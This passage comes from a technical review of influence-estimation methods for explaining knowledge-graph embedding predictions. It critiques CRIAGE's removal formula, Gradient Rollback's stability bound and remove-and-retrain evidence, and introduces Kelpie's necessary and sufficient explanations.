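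| Estimate | Curvature in the first direction | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE's removal formula as printed | 2 + 0.16 = 2.16 | 0.093 |
| Plain influence function | 2 | 0.100 |
| Newton step for removal | 2 − 0.16 = 1.84 | 0.109 |

As in the earlier one-parameter model, the Newton step uses the right curvature, while the plain influence function leaves the removed fact's curvature in.

The printed formula counts that curvature twice. Pezeshkpour and colleagues first derive the effect of adding a fact, where the plus sign is correct because a new fact adds curvature. For removal, they put a minus sign in front of the expression but keep the plus sign inside the brackets. This gives the effect of adding a second copy of the fact, with the direction reversed. Their conference poster gives a shorter formula, the inverse Hessian times the change in gradient, with no correction to the curvature.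 Applied to the existing block, it gives 0.100.

The size of the error depends on *h*, the fact's share of the curvature in its own direction, which is 0.16/2 = 0.08 here. The printed formula divides the plain estimate by 1 + *h*, whereas the Newton step divides it by 1 − *h*. At *h* = 0.08, the printed estimate is 85% of the Newton estimate, and at *h* = 0.5 it is only a third. This can change which fact ranks first. Suppose one fact has a plain estimate of 0.10 and *h* = 0.5, and another has a plain estimate of 0.12 and *h* = 0.08. The Newton step ranks the first fact higher (0.20 against 0.13), but the printed formula ranks it lower (0.07 against 0.11).

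In a dense graph the wrong sign makes little difference, because the average share is small. The shares of all facts with the same object add up to at most the number of dimensions. In Nations, an average entity is the object of 114 training facts, so the average share in a 10-dimensional model is at most 0.09. Nations at 10 dimensions was one of the two settings in which Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that CRIAGE's rankings came close to those from real retraining, so that result is weak evidence about the sign. In WN18RR, where an object typically has two facts, a single fact could have a much larger share.

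### When a removed fact becomes a false one

The derivation treats removal as deleting one term from the loss. This is not always accurate for 1-N scoring, the training method that CRIAGE takes from Dettmers and colleagues. 1-N scoring compares each subject–relation pair in the training data with all entities at once, labeling the known objects 1 and all other entities 0.

Suppose the graph lists Lisbon as located in both Portugal and Europe. After someone deletes (Lisbon, located in, Portugal), the pair (Lisbon, located in) is still in the training data because of Europe. Portugal's label for that pair changes from 1 to 0, so retraining now treats the deleted fact as false. The old pull of 1 − *p* towards *a* disappears, and a push of *p* away from it takes its place. Together they make a change of 1, whatever the value of *p*. The curvature *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both labels, so the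 Hessian block needs no correction:

$$I \approx b^{\top} H_o^{-1} a$$

In the worked example, the drop becomes 1/2 = 0.5, more than four times the Newton estimate for a plain removal. A step this large also makes the assumption of constant curvature less reliable. The ranking of facts can change too, because CRIAGE gives almost no influence to a fact that the model fits almost perfectly, but turning that fact into a false example could move the object's vector far. CRIAGE's removal formula applies only when the subject–relation pair has no other known object and so drops out of training.

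### What the frozen vectors leave out

Retraining would also change the subject and relation vectors in the target. Pezeshkpour and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible, because the removed fact is attached to the object and affects the target's subject only indirectly. They add that calculating the effect would require third derivatives of the loss. This is doubtful, because the ordinary influence function estimates how every vector would change using only second derivatives, though the size of the full Hessian makes that calculation difficult.

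Assuming that relation vectors stay fixed is reasonable in large graphs. The fact (Rui, nationality, Portugal) directly helps train the "nationality" vector, but an average relation in FB15k-237 has about 1,150 training facts, so removing one should matter little. In Nations the average is 28, so removing one could matter more. The calculation also keeps ConvE's shared network fixed.

Holding the other entities still also affects the estimate for the object itself. Take an object and one other entity, each with a single number, and suppose their joint Hessian is

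$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose removing a fact leaves a pull of 0.2 on the object. If the other entity is frozen, the object moves by 0.2/2 = 0.100. If both can move, the object moves by 0.133 and the other entity moves by 0.067 in the opposite direction. If the full Hessian shows that the loss curves upwards in every direction, freezing the rest of the model can reduce but not increase the estimated movement in the direction of the pull. Freezing can either increase or decrease the estimated effect on the target's score, because the target's subject may also move when it isn't frozen.

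A calculation that moves only Portugal's vector leaves out facts attached only to the subject, Ana. The fact about her birthplace helps train her vector but not Portugal's, so it would have no influence even if it were on the list of candidates. The calculation also leaves out effects that travel through other entities, such as when the fact about Rui's birthplace changes Lisbon's vector, which in turn changes Ana's.

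### Other facts and other models

Pezeshkpour and colleagues extend the method in their appendices but leave testing the extensions to future work. For a fact that shares the target's subject, such as (Ana, born in, Lisbon), they let Ana's vector move instead of the object's, use the Hessian block for her vector, and hold everything else fixed. This estimates the birthplace fact's influence with equally little computation. The formula assumes that the score is linear in the subject's vector, which is true of DistMult but not of ConvE.

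A fact such as (Ana, lives in, Portugal) shares both entities with the target. For such a fact, the method estimates the movement of each entity's vector separately. It then adds the effect of moving Portugal's vector to the effect of moving Ana's, using Portugal's new vector to calculate Ana's effect. In DistMult, this handles the combined change correctly. In the earlier example, where Ana's first number fell from 2 to 1 and Portugal's from 1.5 to 1, the two effects are 1 and 1, which add up to the true drop of 2, whereas the chain rule gave 2.5. However, the method still estimates each movement with the other vector held fixed.

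The formulas also cover adding facts. To search for the most damaging addition, Pezeshkpour and colleagues optimise a vector *a* and train a network to turn it back into a subject and a relation.

TransE, an additive model, needs a different formula because its score depends on a distance. The appendix derives one for facts that share the target's object, but its signs follow the loss as printed, without the minus sign, and take the score to be minus the distance. Combining this formula with a Hessian block from the correctly signed loss would move the object in the wrong direction. TransE also lacks logistic regression's guarantee that the block is positive definite, because a false example pushes the object away from a point, and that example's loss can curve downwards at right angles to the push.

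Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) met the same problem in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, where they used influence functions to trace bias in TransE back to individual facts. They measured an occupation's bias as the average prediction error for women in that occupation minus the average for men. Because they used squared distance, each true fact adds a fixed amount of curvature to the loss with respect to an entity's embedding, and each false example subtracts the same amount. The total can be zero or negative, so they added damping.

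With squared distance, the calculation also takes very little compute, because each entity's block is a single number times the identity matrix and division replaces matrix inversion. Du and colleagues ignored the interactions between entities, as CRIAGE does, but let every entity in the removed fact move. A fact can therefore affect the measured bias if it mentions the occupation or any person who has it, including the facts about subjects that CRIAGE leaves out. For singers, statements of somebody's occupation made up 74% of the 1% of facts whose removal most raised the bias score, and 78% of the 1% whose removal most lowered it. This supports the idea that directly attached facts matter most, although the method gives zero influence to anything more than two steps away.

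To check the estimates, Du and colleagues removed between 500 and 5,000 facts at a time and retrained from scratch. The predicted and actual changes in bias correlated above 0.95 for every occupation. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each covers ten group sizes and both changes tend to grow with group size. For mathematicians, the predicted changes were several times larger than the actual ones.

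## How closely did the single-embedding estimate match leave-one-out retraining?

In the only direct test that Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran, CRIAGE ranked facts in almost the same order as retraining did. The test used two very small graphs, Nations and Kinship, with ten random targets from each and ten numbers in each embedding. For each target, the researchers removed every training fact with the same object, one at a time, retraining the model after each removal and recording the change in the target's score. They then compared the order of these changes with the order CRIAGE predicted.

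An average entity is the object of about 114 training facts in Nations and 39 in Kinship, so the removals took roughly 1,500 training runs. A parallel test of additions used 200 random new facts per target and took another 4,000 runs.

### Comparing two rankings

Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured agreement with two rank correlations. Both are 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's ρ uses the difference *d* between each fact's positions in the two rankings of *n* facts:

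$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's τ looks at every pair of facts and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the estimate swaps the top two of five facts, ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8, because one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order. If it instead puts the most influential fact last and moves the others up one place, ρ falls to 0 and τ to 0.2. Spearman's ρ falls further because it squares the differences in rank, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones.

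### The results

These are the averages over ten targets for removing facts:

| Method | Nations ρ | Nations τ | Kinship ρ | Kinship τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CRIAGE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| The model's score for the removed fact | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A τ of 0.85 means that CRIAGE ordered about 92% of the pairs in Nations correctly, compared with 98% for the full influence function. On Kinship, the figures are about 97% and 99%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attribute the difference to the full Hessian, which covers all the parameters. The gap may be wider on Nations because CRIAGE keeps relation vectors fixed, and an average relation has only 28 training facts there, compared with 154 in Kinship.

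The results for additions were nearly the same as for removals, with a ρ of 0.95 on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship. CRIAGE's printed formula has the correct sign for additions but the wrong one for removals, so the sign error probably made little difference on these graphs.

The full influence function estimated the change in the target's loss, while the true ranking used its score. The comparison is still fair because, for a given target, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score multiplied by a constant, so to first order both quantities rank the facts the same way.

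Without the Hessian, the influence function is the dot product of gradients described earlier, which does not account for curvature. Suppose one fact pulls the first number of a vector with strength 0.3, another pulls the second number with strength 0.1, and both numbers matter equally to the target. The dot product ranks the first fact higher. But if the curvature is 10 for the first number and 1 for the second, dividing by it gives movements of 0.03 and 0.1, and the order reverses. If the curvature were the same in every direction, the Hessian would not affect the ranking. The drop to 0.12 therefore suggests that the curvature on Nations was very uneven. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not discuss why the drop on Kinship was so much smaller.

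The model's own score was included to test the idea that removing the facts the model is most confident about would have the largest effect. The influence formula gives no reason to expect this, because a fact with a probability near 1 has little effect on the vectors and its score contains no information about the target.

### Running time

The earlier timing test used subsets of Kinship with 20 to 100 entities and measured how long each method took to find one influential change, averaged over ten facts. The full influence function's time, plotted on a chart that runs to 1,600 seconds, grew with the square of the number of entities. At that rate, going from 100 entities to the 14,541 in FB15k-237 would multiply the time by about 21,000. This estimate applies to software that builds the whole Hessian, which the iterative methods described earlier avoid doing.

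CRIAGE can also be slow on larger datasets. Lawrence and colleagues report that it took three hours to find an explanation on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings.

### How demanding was the test?

CRIAGE's explanation is the fact it ranks as most influential, and that fact can be the wrong one even when the rank correlation is high. With 114 facts, a ranking could put the most influential fact last, keep the others in the right order, and still get a ρ of 0.95 and a τ of 0.96, both higher than CRIAGE's on Nations. Such an extreme mistake is unlikely, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report how often the top fact was the right one. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the changes, so estimates that were all half the true value would still get a correlation of 1.

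Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested ten targets per graph, which is a small sample, and reported only averages. An average ρ of 0.94 could come from ten similar results, or from nine targets at 0.99 and one at 0.49. They also don't specify whether the test used DistMult or ConvE.

The graphs themselves favour the method. A ten-dimensional DistMult model of Nations has 700 parameters and 1,592 training facts, more than two facts per parameter. On the larger benchmarks, a 200-dimensional model has about 11 parameters per training fact for FB15k-237 and about 94 for WN18RR. An object has about 114 facts in Nations but about two in WN18RR, so removing one fact is a much smaller change in Nations.

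As mentioned earlier, Lawrence and colleagues object that Pezeshkpour and colleagues retrained from already trained models. They also write that the earlier work used non-standard strategies and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) to make sure that training converged. Pezeshkpour and colleagues mention neither practice in their paper, its appendices or the front page of their code repository. The paper describes a common optimiser, AdaGrad, and settings chosen by a search on validation data. Both objections therefore rest on Lawrence and colleagues' account.

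If that account is right, both practices would have helped the estimate match retraining, because it assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss and that retraining shifts this minimum only slightly. A model retrained from scratch may end up in a different minimum.

The high correlations fit this account. An estimate can hardly reach a correlation of 0.99 with a very noisy ranking, so the retrained models must have differed very little for reasons other than the missing fact. Ordinary retraining involves random choices, including the order of the training facts and the selection of false examples, which could easily reorder facts with similar influence. Méroué and colleagues studied the effects of such choices by changing one random seed at a time. Continuing from a trained model would reduce this noise, but so would fixing the seeds, so we can't tell from the correlations which of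 the two happened.

It is also unclear whether the retraining left each removed fact out or treated it as false. Under 1-N scoring, a removed fact becomes a false example if its subject and relation have another known object. Nations has at most 14 × 56 = 784 subject–relation pairs for its 1,592 training facts, so more than half of the facts must share their pair with another. CRIAGE's formula does not cover facts that become false examples, so the close match suggests that the retraining did leave the removed facts out. However, the match could also arise if nearly all the removed facts became false examples and had similar probabilities beforehand.

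Lawrence and colleagues later tested CRIAGE on Nations under stricter conditions, retraining from scratch. Removing its top-ranked fact lowered the prediction's probability in 91% of cases, compared with 49% for a random neighbouring fact. CRIAGE usually gets the direction of the effect right, at least for the fact it ranks first. The test did not compare whole rankings, so it is not evidence for or against the 0.94. For influence functions more generally, *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reports that recent experiments found poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining.

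### Rules from influential facts

On larger graphs, Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the explanations indirectly. They used CRIAGE to find the most influential fact for each prediction in YAGO3-10, then looked for two-step patterns that connected these facts to the predictions and kept those that appeared more than 90% of the time. The influential fact is always the second condition in the pattern.

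| Found in | If | and | then |
|---|---|---|---|
| both models | A is married to C | C has child B | A has child B |
| both models | A is located in C | C is located in B | A is located in B |
| DistMult only | A deals with C | C participated in B | A participated in B |
| DistMult only | A is located in C | C has capital B | A is located in B |
| ConvE only | A has advisor C | C graduated from B | A graduated from B |
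| ConvE only | A is located in C | C has neighbour B | A is located in B |
| ConvE only | A has capital C | C is located in B | A exports B |

Some of these rules are sensible inferences, but others are plainly bad, such as the one that would place Lisbon in Spain because Portugal borders Spain. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call ConvE's use of neighbours incorrect. But a bad rule can still correctly explain a model's prediction. ConvE may have learned to rely on neighbouring countries, and CRIAGE would then be right to pick the border fact. A sensible rule could also come from a wrong explanation, if the model had relied on something else. Only retraining without the facts could settle either case, and this check did not include any retraining.

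In 2015, Yang and colleagues used the structure of DistMult to extract rules from it, and all four of their rules listed in the CRIAGE paper also appear among CRIAGE's rules for DistMult. (The paper's text mistakenly says that the older rules contain all of CRIAGE's.) This agreement is some evidence that the patterns are present in DistMult's embeddings, but it doesn't show that removing a particular fact would weaken a particular prediction. The older method also cannot be used to check ConvE. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't compare CRIAGE's results with randomly chosen neighbouring facts, which might produce some of the same rules because the patterns are common in the graph.

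### Finding planted errors

The other indirect check was the search for planted false facts described earlier. With one guess, CRIAGE found 42% of the false facts when both subject and relation were random, and 55% when only the subject was. With two guesses, it found 62% and 76%. Random guessing found 20% with one guess and 39% with two. Each version had 100 cases, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, so CRIAGE was clearly better than guessing. Choosing the neighbour with the lowest score found only 16% and 26% in the two versions with one guess.

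These percentages measure how often the least influential fact was the planted one. They would equal the accuracy of the influence estimates only if false facts always had the least influence, and there is no reason they should. A false fact can shift an object's vector a lot because it fits badly with the others, and that shift may raise the target's score, so even perfect estimates could miss many of the errors. The task also tests the bottom of the ranking, whereas an explanation comes from the top. On their poster, Pezeshkpour and colleagues define the suspect as the fact whose removal causes the smallest drop in score. Taken literally, this definition favours facts whose removal would raise the score over facts that have no effect.

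Comparing CRIAGE's estimates with actual retraining would show whether its misses came from poor estimates or from false facts that really were influential. Random guessing succeeded 20% of the time, which implies about five neighbours per target, so the comparison would take around 500 training runs for each kind of error.

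## Can influence be recorded while the model trains?

Lawrence and colleagues' method, Gradient Rollback, records each fact's influence during training, whereas influence functions and CRIAGE start from the finished model and estimate how it would shift without a fact. If the program processes one fact at a time, each change to the vectors comes from a known fact, so the program can add up the changes from each fact. Subtracting a fact's total from the finished model then approximates a model that never saw the fact.

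### Keeping the record

For each training fact *x*, the program stores three vectors, one each for the fact's subject, relation and object. All three start at zero. Whenever training takes a step on *x*, the program adds the resulting change to them. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate (step size) of αₜ at step *t*, the stored total γₓ changes like this:

$$\gamma_x \leftarrow \gamma_x - \alpha_t \nabla L(x,\theta_t)$$

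After training, the estimated influence on a target *z* is its score with the finished vectors minus its score once the stored total has gone:

$$I(x,z) \approx \psi(z;\theta) - \psi(z;\theta-\gamma_x)$$

In their experiments, Lawrence and colleagues use the target's probability instead of its score. The method needs no Hessian or damping and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum.

Suppose the steps on (Ana, born in, Lisbon) together raised the first number in Ana's vector by 1 and didn't change the others. Rolling back those steps changes her vector the same way retraining did in the earlier example, so the estimated influence of her birthplace on Portugal's score is again 1.5.

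A fact that shares no entity or relation with the target gets an influence of exactly zero, because none of its three stored vectors appears in the target's score. For example, Rui's birthplace gets zero influence on Ana's nationality. Storing only three vectors per fact also omits changes to the vectors of false answers. On FB15k-237, Lawrence and colleagues used 500 random false answers for each training fact, and each training step changed the vectors of those answers too.

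The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which bases each step partly on a running average of earlier gradients. Some of the change recorded for one fact therefore comes from facts the model trained on earlier.

### What later steps would have done

A model with a single number *e* and two facts, A and B, shows the largest omission. Each fact has a target of 1 and a loss of ½(*e* − 1)². Training starts at *e* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes one step on each fact. The step on A covers half the distance to 1 and brings *e* to 0.5. The step on B covers half the remaining distance and brings *e* to 0.75. The record is therefore 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

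| Fact removed | *e* after real retraining | *e* after rollback | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The two facts are equally influential, but Gradient Rollback estimates A's influence as twice B's because A came first. Without A, the step on B would have started from 0 and moved *e* by 0.5 instead of 0.25, making up for half of A's missing step. Gradient Rollback misses this because it records only the step actually taken on B. Its estimate for B is exact because no step followed the one on B.

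A step on a later fact with curvature *h* multiplies the existing gap between the two training runs by 1 − α*h*. Here that factor is 0.5, which turns A's original push of 0.5 into a true influence of 0.25. Gradient Rollback leaves out all these factors. Like the dot product of gradients, it therefore ignores curvature, though it adds up gradients from the whole of training.

The error can grow as training continues. At a minimum, the pulls of individual facts cancel out but do not disappear, so each fact's record keeps growing after the vectors have stopped moving. The earlier model with two facts and a ridge penalty shows this. Suppose that training starts at zero, uses a constant learning rate of 0.1 and includes both facts and the penalty in every step:

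| Training steps | True influence on the embedding | Gradient Rollback's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 3.56 |

After 100 steps the embedding is 0.67, and rolling back one fact would take it to −2.89. A learning rate that shrinks during training slows this growth, and the facts may still be ranked correctly even when the amounts are far off. Still, the method should work best when training is short. Lawrence and colleagues trained for ten epochs on Nations and for one epoch on FB15k-237 and MovieLens, with a shrinking learning rate. They chose one epoch because the evaluation required so much retraining.

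### Memory and time

With *h* numbers in each vector and |*D*| training facts, the record takes 3*h*|*D*| numbers. For FB15k-237, the 272,115 training facts need 816,345 stored vectors, while the model has 14,778, one for each entity and relation, so the record is 55 times as large as the model. For WN18RR, which has few facts per entity, it is about 6 times as large. Lawrence and colleagues describe the record as about the size of the model, but the two would be equal only in a graph with a third as many facts as entities and relations combined.

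The record is still small in absolute terms on these benchmarks. At the 100 dimensions that Lawrence and colleagues used for FB15k-237, the record takes about 330 megabytes and the model takes about 6 megabytes. The record for a graph with a billion facts and 200 dimensions would take 2.4 terabytes.

Processing one fact at a time may be a bigger drawback than the memory use. Lawrence and colleagues set the batch size to 1 to get exact records, so an epoch on FB15k-237 takes 272,115 steps, compared with 273 for batches of 1,000 facts. Their training run took 17 minutes for one epoch, and the resulting DistMult model had an MRR of 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues reached 0.34 with DistMult on the same data.

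Explaining a prediction requires one evaluation of the scoring function for each neighbouring fact, plus one for the unchanged model. This took an average of 4 seconds on Nations and 6 minutes on FB15k-237. For MovieLens, Lawrence and colleagues report 3 minutes in their main text and an average of 12 minutes in their appendix. Both figures are far below the three hours they report for CRIAGE.

### The stability theorem

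Lawrence and colleagues also prove a bound on the method's error. They build on a 2016 result by Hardt, Recht and Singer about the stability of stochastic gradient descent, meaning how little a model's output changes when one training example changes. Let *f* be an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Suppose that *f* changes by at most *L* per unit of movement in the parameters, and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit. Training takes *T* steps on *n* facts, and the learning rate at step *t* is at most *c*/*t*. With *q* as shorthand for β*c*/(β*c* + 1), a number between 0 and 1, the bound is

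$$\Lambda = \frac{T^{\,q}\,(cL^2)^{1-q}}{q\,(n-1)}$$

Write θ for the parameters after ordinary training and θ′ for those after training without fact *x*. The paper's two theorems are:

$$\text{Theorem 1:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,|f(\theta;z)-f(\theta';z)| \le \Lambda$$

$$\text{Theorem 2:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,|f(\theta-\gamma_x;z)-f(\theta';z)| < \Lambda$$

Theorem 1 bounds the true influence of a fact by Λ, and Theorem 2 bounds the error of Gradient Rollback's estimate by the same Λ. A method that estimated zero influence for every fact would predict *f*(θ; *z*) for the retrained model, so its error would be the left side of Theorem 1, which is also at most Λ. The guarantee for Gradient Rollback is therefore hardly stronger than the guarantee for a method that always estimates zero.

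The only difference is that the inequality in Theorem 2 is strict. In the proof, the advantage comes from subtracting the removed fact's own steps. Both bounds include the term for how later steps on other facts widen the gap, an effect that Gradient Rollback does not track.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For DistMult scores with vectors of length 1, the paper's lemmas give *L* = 2 and β = 4. If *c* = 1, for example, Λ is 0.135 for one epoch on FB15k-237 and 2.4 for ten epochs on Nations. The Nations bound is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A learning rate that shrinks more slowly needs a larger *c*, which pushes Λ towards the number of epochs. The theorems also assume plain gradient descent, not Adam.

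The theorems suggest that the estimates should be better for more stable models. Lawrence and colleagues tested this by retraining without the top-ranked fact for each prediction and comparing the target's new probability with the one Gradient Rollback predicted. They report high Pearson correlations on all three datasets. On Nations, the correlation rose as they put tighter limits on vector length, which makes the model more stable.

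They conclude that the method accurately estimates the change in probability, but these correlations compare the probabilities themselves. If three predictions fall from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.18, 0.49 and 0.85, a method that always predicts no change gets a correlation above 0.99. Greater stability would also improve the no-change method's correlation, because the true changes would be smaller. Correlating the estimated changes with the actual ones would be a much harder test.

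### Removing the facts and retraining

The stronger evidence comes from remove-and-retrain tests. For each test question, Lawrence and colleagues took the model's top answer, removed the facts that Gradient Rollback ranked highest and retrained from scratch. For comparison, they removed the same number of random neighbours, counting any fact that shared an entity or relation with the prediction. They used the whole test set for Nations and 100 predictions for each of the other two datasets. These are the results for DistMult, as percentages of predictions:

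| Dataset | Facts removed | Probability fell: random | Probability fell: Gradient Rollback | Top answer changed: random | Top answer changed: Gradient Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 1 | 54 | 93 | 18 | 38 |
| Nations | 10 | 66 | 97 | 36 | 83 |
| Nations | about 261 | 82 | 100 | 70 | 97 |
| FB15k-237 | 1 | 59 | 77 | 35 | 38 |
| FB15k-237 | 10 | 67 | 82 | 45 | 58 |
| FB15k-237 | about 2,900 | 83 | 96 | 59 | 85 |
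| MovieLens | 1 | 53 | 68 | 3 | 20 |
| MovieLens | 10 | 52 | 82 | 14 | 38 |
| MovieLens | about 16,700 | 92 | 100 | 72 | 100 |

On Nations, removing the top-ranked fact lowered the probability in 93% of cases, compared with 54% for a random neighbour, so the method clearly finds facts that support the prediction on this dataset. The advantage is smaller on FB15k-237 (77% against 59%) and MovieLens (68% against 53%), but with 100 predictions each, it is probably not due to chance. These percentages include any fall in probability, so a drop from 0.900 to 0.899 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.1.

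Changes in the top answer are a stricter measure. On FB15k-237, removing one selected fact had almost no advantage over removing a random neighbour, changing the top answer in 38% of cases against 35%. For ComplEx on the same dataset, removing the random neighbour changed the top answer slightly more often, in 69% of cases against 65%. A prediction in FB15k-237 has about 5,500 neighbours by this definition, so removing one at random should rarely change the top answer. Lawrence and colleagues take the high figure for random removal as a sign that the model is unstable on this dataset.

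The rows with the most removals cover every fact with a positive estimated influence. This is about half of all neighbours on the two knowledge graphs and 70% on MovieLens, where it amounts to 16,700 ratings, roughly a sixth of the dataset and too many to use as an explanation.

The fixed seeds and negative samples make it easier to attribute a change to the missing facts. But Lawrence and colleagues ran each setup only once, with one seed, so the results don't show how often another seed would lead to the same explanation.

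They also compared the method with CRIAGE on Nations, using a sigmoid loss because CRIAGE requires one. The top-ranked fact lowered the probability in 92% of cases for Gradient Rollback and 91% for CRIAGE. The difference was larger for changes in the top answer, again as percentages of predictions:

| Method | 1 fact removed | 3 facts | 5 facts | 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours | 3 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
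| CRIAGE | 16 | 36 | 48 | 68 |
| Gradient Rollback, same object only | 25 | 48 | 62 | 68 |
| Gradient Rollback | 27 | 51 | 66 | 73 |

CRIAGE's same-object rule explains little of the gap, because Gradient Rollback still changed 25% of top answers with one removal under the same rule. CRIAGE may have been at a disadvantage because its formula assumes a model at a minimum, which ten epochs of training may not have reached.

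Lawrence and colleagues give three examples of explanations for FB15k-237. For the prediction that Lycoming County uses the US dollar, the top-ranked fact is that Delaware County does. For the prediction that Bandai is in the video game industry, it is that Midway Games is, and for the release of *Inception* in Denmark, it is that the film *Bird* was released there. The researchers consider these explanations reasonable, noting for instance that both counties are in Pennsylvania. In all three cases, the fact has the same relation and object as the target, so rolling it back changes two of the three vectors in the target's score. That may favour such facts over one like Lycoming County's location, which shares only one vector with the target.

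### A less favourable test

Bhardwaj and colleagues found no such advantage. In their deletion tests, they removed one neighbouring fact per prediction and retrained. The MRR started at 1.00, so a lower value means that the removed facts mattered more. Their published results for Gradient Rollback came from code with a software error, so the table also gives the corrected values:

| Dataset | Model | Random neighbour | Gradient Rollback, published | Gradient Rollback, corrected |
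|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Even with the correction, Gradient Rollback's choices did less damage than random ones for all four models on WN18RR, while the influence function lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.28. ConvE is the least fair test of the method, because the three stored vectors leave out changes to the shared network. Lawrence and colleagues designed Gradient Rollback for models where each training step changes only a few parameters.

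Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. One is that the method probably works only with a batch size of 1, since it has to track the updates from each fact separately. This is plausible, because if one batch contains both Ana's birthplace and her employer, the optimiser makes a single change to her vector, which doesn't show how much each fact contributed. The program could calculate a separate gradient for each fact, but that would lose much of the speed of batching.

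Their other reason, that Gradient Rollback adds up a fact's gradients without taking the target into account, does not fit the method's definition. The stored total is the same for every target, but the method then subtracts it from the vectors used in the target's score. In the example with Ana, the same record for her birthplace gives an influence of 1.5 on Portugal, 1 on Brazil and −1 on Norway. Influence functions' estimate of how the parameters would move doesn't depend on the target either. The criticism would apply only to a program that ranked facts by the size of their stored totals.

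The length of training may also matter, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lawrence and colleagues trained their models for a single epoch. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained theirs to a higher accuracy, which probably took many more epochs, and the stored totals can grow far beyond the true influence in that time. But as the vectors settle, each fact's gradient also settles, so a long record should increasingly point in the direction of the final gradient. The dot product of final gradients did about as well as the influence function in the same tests, so an accurate record should have held at least some useful information. Mixed-up updates within batches are therefore the more likely cause.

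The two sets of results on FB15k-237 conflict less than they seem to. Lawrence and colleagues found that removing the fact Gradient Rollback ranked first changed DistMult's top answer in 38% of cases, while removing a random neighbour changed it in 35%. In the corrected results of the later test, the right answer lost first place in 47% and 48% of cases respectively. Both comparisons suggest that, on this dataset, Gradient Rollback's top-ranked fact is no better than a random neighbour at overturning a prediction. Gradient Rollback's clear success with single facts is on Nations, a graph of 14 entities, and in predicting whether a probability will rise or fall.

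## Is it enough to retrain only the entity being explained?

*Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) introduced Kelpie. This method estimates influence by copying one entity from the prediction, leaving out some of that entity's facts, and training the copy's embedding while the rest of the model stays fixed. It can also look for several facts that together support a prediction.

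### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Suppose a model answers the question (Barack Obama, nationality, ?) with the USA. Kelpie explains this using only facts about Obama, the subject. If the model had predicted the subject instead, Kelpie would use facts about the object.

A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts about Obama that changes the model's top answer to the question when they are removed and the model is retrained. *Explaining Link Prediction with Kelpie*, by Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, gives an example with two facts, that Obama was born in Honolulu and that he was president of the USA. They form a necessary explanation if the model retrained without them no longer answers "USA" and no smaller set has that effect.

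A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of facts about Obama that would give other entities the same answer. In the same example, this set contains only the presidency. The presidency is sufficient if adding the false fact (Édith Piaf, president of, USA) makes the retrained model predict that Piaf was American, and the same works for other people. It may not be necessary, because Obama's membership of the 109th US Congress could also support the prediction.

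Write top(*s*, *r*) for the entity that the model ranks first, with the training graph as a subscript. For a set of facts *X* about the subject *s*, and a set *C* of random entities that do not yet get the answer *o*, the two conditions are

$$\text{necessary:}\quad \mathrm{top}_{G\setminus X}(s,r)\neq o$$

$$\text{sufficient:}\quad \mathrm{top}_{G\,\cup\, X_{s\to c}}(c,r)=o \;\text{ for every } c \in C$$

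where $X_{s\to c}$ is the same set of facts with *c* in place of *s*. Both definitions refer to full retraining, which Kelpie replaces with an estimate.

### Training a copy

Kelpie starts by filtering the subject's facts. For each fact, it takes the other entity and counts the links on the shortest path from it to the predicted answer, ignoring the direction of the links. Suppose the subject is Obama and the predicted answer is the USA. His presidency gets 0 because the other entity is the USA itself. His birth in Honolulu gets 1 because Honolulu is in the USA. The fact that Bill Gates supported him gets 2 because the path goes through Seattle. Kelpie keeps the 20 facts with the shortest paths. An average entity has 37 facts in FB15k-237, so the filter discards almost half of them, while in WN18RR it usually discards none.

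The next step adds a new entity to the trained model, with the same facts as Obama and a random starting vector. Training then adjusts only this vector. A second copy goes through the same process without the candidate facts *X*. Kelpie compares where the two copies rank the original answer:

$$\text{relevance}(X) = \text{rank}(o)\text{ for the copy without }X \;-\; \text{rank}(o)\text{ for the full copy}$$

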